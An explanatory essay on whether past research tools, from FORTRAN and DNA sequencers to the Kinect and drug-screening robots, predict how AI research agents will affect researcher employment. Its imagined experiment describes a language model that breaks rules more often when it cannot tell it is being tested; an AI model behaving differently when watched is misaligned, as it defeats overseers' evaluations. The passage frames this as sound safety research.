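# Why the history of research automation may not predict the effects of AI research agents

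## The argument from past research tools, and the terms it needs

Research automation is the use of machines and software for work that scientists would otherwise do by hand. Compilers, which turn readable code into processor instructions, took over a job that programmers once did line by line. DNA sequencers took over reading genetic code, and robots in drug companies test hundreds of thousands of chemical compounds. In the past few years, companies have added AI research agents, which are general-purpose AI systems that plan and carry out many kinds of research steps with little instruction. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) observe in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms* that most discussions of AI place it in the same line of tools as the telescope, the microscope and the computer.

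Many people draw a forecast about jobs from that lineage. Written out as steps, it runs as follows.

1. Past tools made particular steps of research much cheaper.
2. While those tools spread, the number of researchers grew.
3. AI research agents are another such tool.
4. So the number of researchers, safety researchers included, will grow.

Seth's Blog's *Jevons paradox is not surprising* (2024) gives a shorter, popular version of the argument, in which demand for programmers rises once AI learns to write code, because people want more of the better code. The paradox comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons. As the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts, Jevons argued in 1865 that steam engines that burned less fuel would not save England's coal, since people would find more uses for the engines. Roblog's *Jevons only knows* (2025) notes that many of the people now applying the idea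 to industries affected by AI are executives of AI companies, and that their argument could be wishful thinking or a cynical distraction. It also separates growth in an industry's output from growth in its employment. Agriculture grew enormously in output but shed most of its workers. Step 4 is a forecast about people, so more research alone would not make it true.

Safety researchers work on making AI systems safe. They test models for dangerous abilities and for deception, look for the causes inside the model, design training methods and monitoring, and check other people's claims that a system is fit for release. They work in companies, non-profits, universities and governments, and there are few of them compared with the people who build AI. Their number matters because training one takes years, so funders and students have to guess future demand now, and because safety work may fall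 behind AI capability. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capability.

### Whether the tools caused the growth

The number of researchers has certainly grown. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that the "effective number" of researchers in the United States has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Their figure is not a headcount. They took national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films, and divided it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college:

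effective researchers = research spending ÷ skilled wage

The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. It would rise even if a laboratory spent more on machines and hired nobody. The series therefore tracks funding and can't be used to measure the effect of any tool.

Bloom and colleagues also offer another explanation for the hiring. They define research productivity as the growth rate of the economy's overall efficiency divided by the effective number of researchers, and find that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. In semiconductors, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip companies may have hired because each doubling was harder than the last and customers kept paying for it. Better design software may also have made more engineers worth hiring. The hiring totals are consistent with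 both explanations, and with a third in which software kept hiring lower than it would otherwise have been.

Recent world figures have the same weakness. ALLEA's *The Race against Time for Smarter Development*, a summary of UNESCO's science report by the federation of European academies, gives a 13.7% rise in the number of researchers between 2014 and 2018. Research spending rose by 19.2% over the same period and the world economy by 14.8%. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), world research spending grew by 4.9% a year after inflation from 2015 to 2023, rising from 1.71% to 1.92% of world output. Attributing the growth in researchers to tools would require comparing fields that adopted a tool with similar fields that did not, or following one field through the change while allowing for its budget. Step 2 is true, but it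 shows only that tools and researchers increased together.

### The objection that judgment stayed with people

A different doubt concerns step 3. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang (2026) divides the automation of social science into four waves. Statistical packages such as SPSS and Stata took over calculation from the 1970s to the 1990s. Web scraping and online surveys took over much of data collection in the 2000s, and machine-learning programs began to classify text in bulk in the 2010s. In each of these waves, machines took over a rule-bound task while researchers kept the design, interpretation and theory. The fourth wave, which began around 2024, extends automation to multi-step reasoning, and Zhang lists what remains human in it as an "Open question".

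In step 3, "another such tool" can mean that agents, like compilers, make steps of research take less work, or that agents, like compilers, leave people to choose the problems and judge the results. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but the second may or may not be true. Step 4 depends on the second, because choosing problems and judging results was the work that earlier tools left for the extra researchers.

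Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects the resemblance to past research tools to end soon. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. This is one person's estimate from public information, and Clark calls it a reluctant one. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is compatible with Clark's forecast for 2028. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl are less definite. They find it debatable whether AI models would be scientists' tools or their replacements if much of the understanding of a subject moved from scientists' heads into the models, as the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan propose.

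Zhang is closer to the reassuring side, arguing that researchers should never delegate "field judgment", the sense of what specialists find live or stale. Zhang considers this knowledge tacit because people acquire it over years of conferences and rejected papers and cannot write it down for a machine. Zhang presents the argument as a conceptual framework, illustrated with a set of 26 research skills for an AI agent, and says it is not an empirical test. Without such a test, the framework is weak support for the claim that researchers should never delegate this judgment.

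### Narrow tools and AI research agents

A narrow tool is a machine or program that performs one specified research step, such as translating code or reading DNA. An AI research agent covers more steps and does more of its own planning. Zhang contrasts agents with plain chatbots, which take one query, return one answer, and cannot access files or run anything. An agent can read and write files, run statistical code, query databases, search the web and start other agents on parallel tasks, and it keeps track of the work from the literature review to the draft.

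Some systems fall between the two. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through cycles of forming hypotheses and testing them physically. Adam thus carried out the whole research cycle, which no compiler does. But according to *Virtual Laboratories* (2025), even the best of these "robot scientists" are built around a single laboratory process, and adapting one to a new discipline takes a great deal of engineering. For forecasting jobs, Adam belongs with the narrow tools, because a biologist whose experiments it took over could turn to others that it had no means of doing.

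King thinks foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data), agents and laboratory robots now make far more general systems possible, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. This is a change of degree. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a five-level scale of autonomy, L0 to L4. At L1, assistance speeds researchers up without taking any authority from them. At L2, people hand over selected tasks, with constrained goals and outside checks.

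### Execution, judgment and the six phases of AI research

Execution means carrying out a chosen research plan, such as by coding, measuring or running experiments. Judgment means deciding which problems, methods and results deserve time and belief. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl use "research judgment" a little more narrowly, for generating questions and hypotheses but not for deciding whether to believe the results. They connect it to what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, the step from a surprising fact to a guess that would explain it.

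A list of researchers' tasks helps show where each occurs. The standard American catalogue of occupations, O\*NET, covers about 1,000 jobs, but it describes computer scientists' tasks in terms as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a finer list for AI laboratories. It has more than sixty tasks in six phases and scores each task on how far current AI automates it, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores are subjective and that future systems might make progress by routes very unlike present human research. In September 2026 OpenAI used the six phases to classify the output of its coding agents. The short descriptions below follow OpenAI's, and the right-hand column applies the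 distinction between execution and judgment to them.

| Phase | What it includes | Execution or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judgment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Mostly judgment |
| Build | Code and datasets | Execution |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Execution |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work | Execution in computing the results, judgment in interpreting them |
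| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Execution in drafting, judgment in what to claim |

In an imaginary experiment, a safety researcher suspects that a language model breaks rules less often when it can tell it is being tested. She drops a study of medical advice to pursue this because, if she is right, the company's other safety tests understate the danger. Her design calls for 400 prompts that each give the model a chance to break a stated rule. Half look like an exam and half look like ordinary office work. Building the experiment means writing the prompts, a script to send them and a program to grade the replies. Running it takes an afternoon, including restarting a job that crashes.

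Then she analyses the results. The model broke the rule in 8 of the 200 exam prompts and 18 of the 200 office prompts. A common significance test gives a probability of about 0.04 that chance alone would produce so large a gap. With a standard correction for small numbers, the same test gives about 0.07. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the two versions disagree on whether the gap is significant. Software can produce both figures in a second, but the researcher still has to decide which to trust, whether the office prompts differed in some other way (perhaps they were longer), and whether another 2,000 prompts are worth the money. Last, she communicates the results. She writes up the experiment and decides whether to tell colleagues that their earlier results are unreliable.

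Most of her hours went into building and running. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 likewise said that hypotheses were quick to form and implementation was slow, and that both were crucial. A tool could therefore remove most of the hours in a project but almost none of the judgment.

The phases overlap, however. Execution includes small judgments, such as choosing to restart the crashed job unchanged. Zhang makes this point about social science, where the boundary between what to delegate and what to keep "cuts through every stage" of a project. Epoch AI met the same difficulty. It split tasks more finely where they call for "taste", such as deciding to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage such tasks. OpenAI counted high-level planning as a minimal share of what its agents wrote, though a decision that determines a month's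 work may take one line.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists say that a tool substitutes for workers if it does their work instead of them, and complements them if it makes their remaining work more valuable. One tool can do both to the same person. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) has a medical example. Cheap machine prediction lowers the value of a doctor's skill at predicting, but it also makes diagnosis more frequent, which raises the value of the judgment needed to discuss a patient's feelings about risks and side effects.

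Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, turn the idea into a model. A worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round there is a probability γ (gamma) that the worker spots something to improve, an ability that they call opportunity judgment. Each improvement brings a net benefit M, its value less the cost of the effort. The process stops the first time the worker spots nothing. The expected value of the whole process is then

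V = γM ÷ (1 − γ)

A worker with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a worker with γ = 0.8 makes four. If M is 10, their work is worth 10 and 40. If both get a tool that makes each improvement easier and so doubles M to 20, their work is worth 20 and 80, and the gap between them grows from 30 to 60. The tool complements opportunity judgment, meaning that it makes this judgment more valuable. Both workers also put in less effort of their own, so the tool substitutes for skill at implementation.

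The result is weaker for a second kind of judgment, called payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do about a finding. A doctor uses it to pick a treatment once there is a diagnosis. A tool complements payoff judgment only if people don't respond by cutting their own effort so much that the output gets worse.

Neither result is about how many researchers a laboratory employs. When judgment becomes more valuable, a laboratory can pay its present researchers more or have them run more projects. The simple version of the model assumes that γ is the worker's own and stays the same with or without the tool, which is a fair description of a compiler or drawing software. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb note that a tool might raise γ directly, and their general model allows for generative AI that supplies some judgment itself. Suppose an agent could spot improvements with probability 0.8 unaided. The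 work would then be worth 80 without a worker, and a worker with γ = 0.8 would add value only by noticing what the agent missed.

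## What compilers, DNA sequencers and motion sensors did to research staff

Before 1954, programmers did nearly all their work in machine language or something close to it. They listed the computer's elementary operations one at a time and kept track of where each number sat in memory. FORTRAN, a compiler that IBM released for its 704 computer in April 1957, automated the translation of formulas into such lists. John Backus, who led the project, described in 1957, 1958 and 1981 how it worked and what it saved, but the compiler's effect on jobs is much harder to establish.

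### How FORTRAN turned formulas into instructions

The programmer's input was a formula in nearly ordinary notation. To find a root of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0, for example, the programmer punched one line onto a card:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `*` means multiply, `**` means raise to a power, and `SQRTF` takes a square root. A 704 running the translator program then converted the deck of cards into machine instructions.

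*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes how the translator turned a formula into machine instructions. It gave every operation a level number, based on the brackets and the usual rules of precedence, so that working through the levels in order gave the right answer. To calculate the root, the program halved B, squared the result, multiplied A by C, subtracted, took the square root, added, and divided by A. B/2 occurs twice in the formula, but the translator had the program compute it only once, and square it by simple multiplication because the general routine for powers took longer.

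Repeated calculations along a list of numbers were harder to translate, because the 704 had only three index registers, which keep the machine's place in such a list. The translator first wrote the program as though the machine had plenty of them, then analysed the order in which the program's parts would run, and finally rewrote it to use three.

The FORTRAN compiler produced programs that ran about as fast as handwritten ones, which many programmers had thought impossible. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that they saw their work as a creative art that needed human inventiveness. Earlier automatic systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, which had convinced them that nobody could automate efficient programming.

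### What FORTRAN saved

Backus and colleagues estimated that preparing the problem made up about two-thirds of the total cost of most scientific and engineering work on large computers, and that planning, writing and debugging the program usually took more than 90% of the elapsed time. Backus's later history puts programming and debugging at up to three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. That figure is based on computer centres in 1954, where the programmers usually cost at least as much as the computer and debugging used between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the computer and the programmers each cost 100 and debugging takes half the computer's time, programming and debugging cost 150 out of 200.

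FORTRAN cut this cost steeply. Backus, in *Automatic Programming* (1958), cites the records of the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming company, where a debugged instruction obtained through FORTRAN cost about a quarter as much as one written in symbolic machine code. By then some sixty installations could use FORTRAN, and recent reports indicated that it was producing more than half of the instructions for their machines. If preparation was two-thirds of the cost of a solved problem, and FORTRAN cut all of it to a quarter, the whole cost fell by half:

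1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Backus and colleagues also describe a single job. A programmer took a one-day course and wrote 47 statements in four hours, which the computer translated into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The FORTRAN team chose this example and warned that such cases seldom measure a system well. The example does look favourable, because the job yielded about 21 instructions per statement, while the average Backus gave a year later was 7, not counting library routines.

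The job is more useful as an example of what the programmer still had to do. His first run gave wrong answers because the translator had accurately converted a statement he had written incorrectly. He found the mistake by studying the output, corrected the line and ran the program again.

Scientists and engineers also still chose the problems, which by 1958 included jet engines, nuclear reactors, weather forecasts and X-ray diffraction. The FORTRAN project aimed partly to let them write programs themselves. FORTRAN therefore substituted for knowledge of the machine and made having a problem to compute more worthwhile. It also made some projects practical for the first time. Backus reports that people writing a program to prove geometry theorems, which they expected to reach 16,000 instructions, thought it would be virtually impossible to write in machine code.

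### Counting programmers

If most of the cost of an instruction was labour, cutting that cost to a quarter meant that customers had to want about four times as many instructions to keep the same number of programmers busy. Demand eventually grew by far more than that. According to American census records, there were 12,000 computer specialists in 1960, the first year the occupation was counted, and almost 2.5 million in 2000. But the count starts three years after FORTRAN's release, so there is no earlier figure against which to measure the compiler's effect.

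The Census Bureau report *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016) gives occupation counts starting in 1970. The Bureau converted the earlier counts to its 2010 list of occupations to make the years comparable.

| Year | Workers in IT occupations | Share of US labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% |
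| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% |

The two figures for 2000 differ by about 900,000 because they are based on different lists of occupations. Beckhusen's list covers support staff, network administrators and managers as well as people who write programs. The Bureau listed 3 computing occupations in 1970 and 12 in 2010, and between 1990 and 2000 it split two of them into eight.

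Counting only programmers is harder still. In 2014, "computer programmers" were 9.9% of employed IT workers, or roughly 440,000 people, and "software developers" were another 1.1 million. Officially, programmers write and test code from specifications that developers draw up, but many people do both, so the number of programmers was about 440,000 or about 1.5 million, depending on whether developers are counted. *How many programmers are there?*, a page on The Computer Boys, the historian Nathan Ensmenger's website, describes the same problem with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau began to track programmers only in 1972 and changed its categories and methods in 1983 and 2000. Ensmenger thinks the second change explains an apparent fall in programmers after 2000, since some moved to a new category.

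Relabeling could not have turned thousands of people into millions, so the growth is real. Its cause is less clear, because computers also became much cheaper and more common in the same decades. The UNIVAC I, an early commercial machine, cost $1.5 million in 1951. Annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to nearly 20 million in 1990. Compilers made each program cheaper to write, and cheaper computers created more uses for programs. The census series can't separate the two effects.

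The series is also a poor guide to research jobs, since only 15,580 of the IT workers in 2014, or 0.35%, were computer and information research scientists. It mostly reflects the spread of computing into offices, shops and homes. A forecast for researchers based on the growth of programming assumes that research has unmet demand, as programming did.

### Whether there were coders to replace

In the usual story of early computing, programmers planned calculations and lower-paid coders turned the plans into machine instructions, until compilers replaced the coders. If that were right, FORTRAN would have eliminated one research job while another grew.

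The distinction between programmers and coders goes back to a report by the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, who separated drawing a flow diagram from the "routine" work of coding it. Few employers organised the work that way. At a summer conference at MIT in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups distinguished coders from programmers, and only one company, Douglas Aircraft, strictly separated the two. When a visitor asked how many programmers and coders it took to keep a UNIVAC busy, the manufacturer's representative replied that the company had operators and programmers and did not distinguish programmers from coders. In 1959, the US Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing. They included a "coding clerk", who turned information from reports into codes for processing, but no occupation devoted to converting flow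 charts into instructions.

The coder owed much of this prominence to Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department and promoted compilers in many public talks. Three articles that Hopper and her team published in 1955 contain 60% of all mentions of a human "coder" in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper admitted that nobody had ever clearly distinguished coders from programmers, and suggested that "coder" had begun as a pay grade between trainee and programmer.

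A few people did work as coders, and some junior staff may have mostly written code without having that job title. But there is good evidence that in most places the same person did the planning and the coding. In those places the compiler took over part of a job, and the programmer could spend the saved hours on planning, debugging or another problem. This helps explain the later growth of programming, and it makes FORTRAN a weak precedent for any tool that also takes over the planning.

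### Sequencing DNA by hand and by machine

DNA carries information in the order of its four chemical letters, or bases, and sequencing means reading that order. Frederick Sanger's 1977 method copies a strand many times while adding altered letters that stop the copying wherever they land. This produces fragments ending at every position in the strand. A scientist draws the fragments through a gel, which sorts them by length, and then reads off the letter that ends each one.

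For years, people sequenced DNA by hand, labelling the fragments with radioactivity, pouring the gels, exposing photographic film and reading the bands by eye. Swan, in *How did genome sequencing change so rapidly?*, remembers spending much of a PhD in the "hot lab", the room for radioactive materials. By the late 1990s Swan was sending the work out to be done on machines that used lasers to detect fluorescent labels on the altered letters. Machines that used thin capillary tubes instead of slabs of gel then made sequencing fast enough for the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA.

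Automated sequencers kept Sanger's chemistry but changed how much DNA a laboratory could read and where the reading happened. According to Pisano, in *The Core of DNA Sequencing*, an automated instrument could do in a day what would take a team of researchers weeks. The instruments were too expensive for most single laboratories, so universities and hospitals put them in central "core" facilities. Pisano's example is a facility at the Dana Farber/Harvard Cancer Center, where a biologist sent in a few micrograms of DNA and got back a sequence. Its two machines typically ran 1,000 samples a day and read about 600 good letters from each, for a total of some 600,000 letters a day.

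Biologists still decided which DNA was worth sequencing and what the sequence meant, but the work of reading it moved from students and technicians in many laboratories to a small staff who looked after the machines. The machines also created new work. Samples now needed careful preparation, because each type of sequencer takes DNA fragments of a different length, and the output needed software to assemble and check it. Swan, writing at the Earlham Institute, a British genomics centre, describes bioinformaticians (biologists who analyse data by computer) supporting an "ever-expanding range" of sequencing machines, protocols and kinds of investigation. By then the institute had closed its capillary sequencing operation, though some customers still wanted the service.

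Some of the new work was routine. A study of synthetic biology laboratories by Ribeiro, Meckin, Balmer and Shapira, summarised in the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*, used observation, interviews and a survey. It found that automation left scientists with plenty of "mundane knowledge work", including checking, sharing and standardising data, and preparing, repairing and supervising robots. These chores help explain why machines that remove hours of handwork don't free the same number of hours for thinking. The study measured how scientists spent their time but didn't measure staff numbers.

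Sequencing therefore shows work moving between occupations, but it does not show whether biology ended up with more staff as a result. Public money for the Human Genome Project paid for both machines and people, so a rise in a sequencing centre's payroll would partly reflect its grants. Robots that test drug compounds raise a different question, which is whether faster testing finds more drugs.

### The Kinect as a natural experiment

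A tool that arrives unexpectedly is better evidence, because nobody has hired or budgeted in anticipation of it. On 4 November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, an Xbox add-on that tracks players' movements in three dimensions without a handheld controller. A week later a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won a race to publish software that let other devices use the sensor's data, and engineers realised they had a cheap research instrument.

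Before the Kinect, researchers in motion sensing wrote their own programs to work out depth and movement from camera images. The programs were slow and error-prone, and most needed customising for each laboratory. The Kinect gave even novices usable three-dimensional data about a scene. It worked badly in bright sunlight, and researchers still had to decide what to use the data for. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis, for their 2020 paper *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, that the topics had moved from how to capture shape and motion to how to use them, for example in robots.

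Furman and Teodoridis studied publications in computer science and electrical engineering from the four years before and the four years after the Kinect's launch. They followed 12,549 researchers who had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 newcomers who first did so afterwards. They matched each group with researchers who had no motion-sensing papers but had similar yearly output, numbers of co-authors and spread of topics before the launch. They also matched the newcomers on closeness to the field, measured by chains of co-authorship. The average number of papers per researcher per year changed as follows.

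| Group | 2007–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-sensing researchers | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Their comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Newcomers | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Their comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison group's change to estimate what would have happened without the tool. For the established motion-sensing researchers, this gives (1.25 ÷ 1.18) ÷ (1.15 ÷ 1.21), or about 1.11, a gain of 11%. The full statistical model, which also adjusts for career age and for fixed differences between people and between years, gives 9%. For newcomers it gives 65%, or 36% if their motion-sensing papers are excluded. Weighting papers by citations gives similar results, so the extra papers were probably not just weaker ones. For both groups, the gap with the comparison researchers was close to zero before the launch and opened soon afterwards.

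The 9% is the more trustworthy number. The study selected motion-sensing researchers by their work before the Kinect existed, but it selected newcomers by whether they published in a new area afterwards, and people who do that are probably in a productive period anyway. Matching on past output can't remove this bias, so 65% probably overstates the effect of the tool, and 36% may too.

The Kinect was also much cheaper than earlier depth-sensing cameras, costing $150 rather than $10,000 to $20,000. Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that the price and the publicity may explain part of the result, but they think automation mattered more. In their data, the institutions with the largest increases in highly cited motion-sensing papers included both rich and poorer ones, which would be unexpected if the low price had been the main cause.

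Established specialists were not harmed on average, and those who had concentrated most on motion sensing broadened their topics the most. Furman and Teodoridis attribute this to academics having varied work and the freedom to choose among their tasks. They had considered it possible beforehand that researchers who worked only in the automated area would publish less or leave research.

The design could not have detected people leaving research, because it includes only researchers who published both before and after the launch. It excludes 442,395 authors who appear only in the earlier years. Most of them will have stopped for ordinary reasons, such as finishing a degree, but any specialist who left research because of the Kinect would also be among them. The 9% gain therefore applies only to researchers who kept publishing.

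The paper's closest measure of headcount is the number of new authors who published a motion-sensing paper in their first year in the database. That number rose from 1,502 in 2010 to 2,985 in 2014, and their share of all new authors rose from 1% to 2.5%. More people entered the field, but this comparison has no control group, and new authors don't necessarily hold new jobs.

Teodoridis had found in an earlier paper, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, that the Kinect did replace specialists within teams. When the cost of motion sensing fell sharply, teams had less need for a motion-sensing expert and were more likely to include specialists from other fields, whom generalists brought in. In *stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation* (Fortune, 2021), Teodoridis describes such technology as a substitute for in-depth expertise. The two papers are compatible because a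 team could do without its motion-sensing specialist while that specialist, with less code to write, started a project on virtual reality. For that to happen, the specialist needed another project worth doing and an employer who allowed it.

### The human computers

Some workers did only the tasks that were automated. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was an occupation. At Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army weapons site, human computers produced the firing tables that gunners used to aim. Mathematicians settled the theory and the method, and someone then wrote a computation sheet that set out each step. The human computers, who were soldiers or local people with reasonable marks in arithmetic, followed the sheet. They looked up values and logarithms, added, subtracted, and copied the results onto further sheets. Goldstine knew this arrangement well, and he and von Neumann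 modeled their proposed division between programmers and coders on it.

Human computers did arithmetic, while other people chose the problem and the method and interpreted the answer. Automating the arithmetic therefore automated a human computer's whole job. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1946, worked about a thousand times faster than earlier machines, and as such computers spread, the occupation disappeared. Some human computers could learn to program or move to other work, but nobody needed more of them to do arithmetic.

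The amount of calculation grew even as fewer people were employed to do it. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published a complete method for calculating the weather in 1922, but nobody could carry it out by hand fast enough for it to be useful. A team including von Neumann produced the first successful numerical forecast on ENIAC in 1950. Computing speeds rose about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970.

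Computers increased research output in the fields that had relied most on hand calculation, which were also the first to adopt them. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) uses records of 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. The study compared subfields that had been heavy users of calculation in the early 1940s with other subfields at the same university, before and after its first computer arrived. It also compared universities that got their first computers in different years. In the calculation-heavy subfields of the physical sciences, publications rose by an estimated 15% and citations by 22%. In those of the social sciences, publications rose by 10% and citations by 32%.

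These figures don't show whether each scientist wrote more papers or the universities hired more scientists in those subfields. Either way, people whose questions required calculation gained, while the people who had done the calculations for them lost.

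## Screening robots and the limits of faster testing

High-throughput screening, in which drug companies use robots to test possible drugs rapidly, made each test much cheaper, but the cost of each new drug rose enormously over the same decades. The test results often fail to match what happens in patients. Electronic computers, by contrast, did sums as well as the people who had done them by hand, so faster arithmetic helped anyone who needed sums.

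### From compound library to patient

A company that wants a new antibiotic starts with a compound library, a store of chemicals from which the drug might come. Chemists decide what belongs in it. During the 1980s and 1990s, they learned to make many variants of a molecule at once, which increased the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.

Biologists then choose the assay, the test each compound has to pass. They might pick a protein that the bacterium can't live without and design a reaction that glows less brightly when a compound blocks the protein. The robot then puts a tiny amount of each compound into its own well on a plastic plate, adds the protein and the other ingredients, and measures the light.

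Compounds that score above a threshold set by people are called hits. A strict threshold uses up many compounds, since a company that accepts only the top thousandth has to test about 1,000 for each hit. Following up on hits is slower. Chemists repeat the test, throw out compounds that merely interfered with the light, and make altered versions of the rest. Biologists test the survivors in living cells and animals for benefits and toxic effects, and managers decide which ones to drop. Doctors then give the best candidates to people, first in small trials for safety and then in larger ones for benefit. About 10% of the candidates that enter human trials win approval, according to the 2026 review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

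The robot only runs the tests, and the most important decision, which assay to use, comes before that. An assay is a disease model, a stand-in for the sick person. The company could test compounds on an isolated protein, on live bacteria in a dish or on infected mice. The protein is the quickest to use but the least like a patient. If blocking it doesn't help people with infections, running more tests on it won't reveal the mistake.

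### A hundredfold rise in cost

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) contrasts the falling cost of research techniques with the rising cost of drugs. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and testing a library of compounds against a protein cost a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s. Yet the drug industry's research cost per new drug, after inflation, doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold increase. Scannell and other colleagues had named this trend Eroom's Law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's Law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

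The measure is crude because it counts every approval equally, although most new drugs bring small benefits and a few change medicine, as Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. American approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, so the rise in cost per drug came from higher spending. Counting drugs differently might change the result by a factor of two or three, but hardly by a hundred.

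Most drug research spending goes to candidates that fail, and most of it goes to steps that robots did not speed up. PhRMA's *Pharmaceutical Industry Profile 2011* (2011), from the trade association of large drug companies in the United States, puts its members' research spending in 2009 at $46.4 billion. About 25% of that paid for all the work before human trials, including screening. If that work had cost nothing, the total would have fallen by only about a quarter, because human trials were a weak link, a necessary step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Choosing better candidates could also have saved much of the rest, by sending fewer bad ones into trials.

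### Predictive validity

The quality of that choice depends on predictive validity, the correlation between a test's scores and the real value they are meant to predict, such as a drug's usefulness in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks every candidate correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Scannell and Bosley gave each candidate a score S on the test and a true value V in patients. In their main analysis both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, with correlation r. The company develops every candidate whose score reaches a threshold s, and a candidate deserves approval if its true value reaches a threshold v. The chance that a developed candidate is a good one is then

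P(S ≥ s and V ≥ v) ÷ P(S ≥ s)

Faster screening raises s, because a company that tests more compounds can be choosier. When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation r by 0.1 often improved the chance that a selected candidate would succeed more than testing ten times as many candidates did, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many. Several weaker tests were also a poor substitute for one good test. In one comparison, using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 took 14 candidates for each success, while using three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 took 70.

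*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, works through a case in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company develops only the top-scoring one in 10,000. Raising the test's predictive validity, r, from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the chosen candidate is good, from 5% to 10%. Getting the same improvement from faster testing alone would take about 40 times as many tests.

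A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a company tests N candidates and develops only the one with the highest score. Measure scores and true values in standard deviations above the average. A candidate with score S has an average true value of r × S, because part of a high score reflects the quirks of the test. So

expected true value of the winner = r × E(N)

where E(N) is the average highest score among N candidates. It is about 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.

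| Predictive validity (r) | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.89 |

At r = 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the result from 1.25 to 1.93. Testing a million adds only about 0.5 more, because the highest score grows more slowly as the library grows. A test with r = 0.77 reaches 1.93 with the original 100 candidates.

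By this measure, the amount of extra testing needed to match an improvement in test quality depends on how many candidates the company already tests. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as running between four and five times as many tests if the company now tests 100 candidates, and about 30 times as many if it tests 10,000. Scannell and Bosley's largest figures apply to searches for very rare successes.

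Speed and validity also multiply each other in the formula, so an increase in one is worth more when the other is high. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates adds about 0.3 when r is 0.2 and about 1.1 when r is 0.8. Faster screening should therefore have made good disease models, and the people who can recognise or build them, more valuable.

Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and mostly got similar results. A harder problem is that nobody can measure r properly in practice. Companies don't give rejected candidates to patients, so they never learn which would have worked. The model shows how much damage a fall in predictive validity would do, but it can't show that it fell.

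### Mice against robots

The evidence for a fall comes from history. Around 1930 the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than a few hundred dyes on infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected them, and further work on it led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. The dye becomes active only after the body breaks it down, so it had no effect on bacteria in a dish, and a robot testing it that way would have rejected it.

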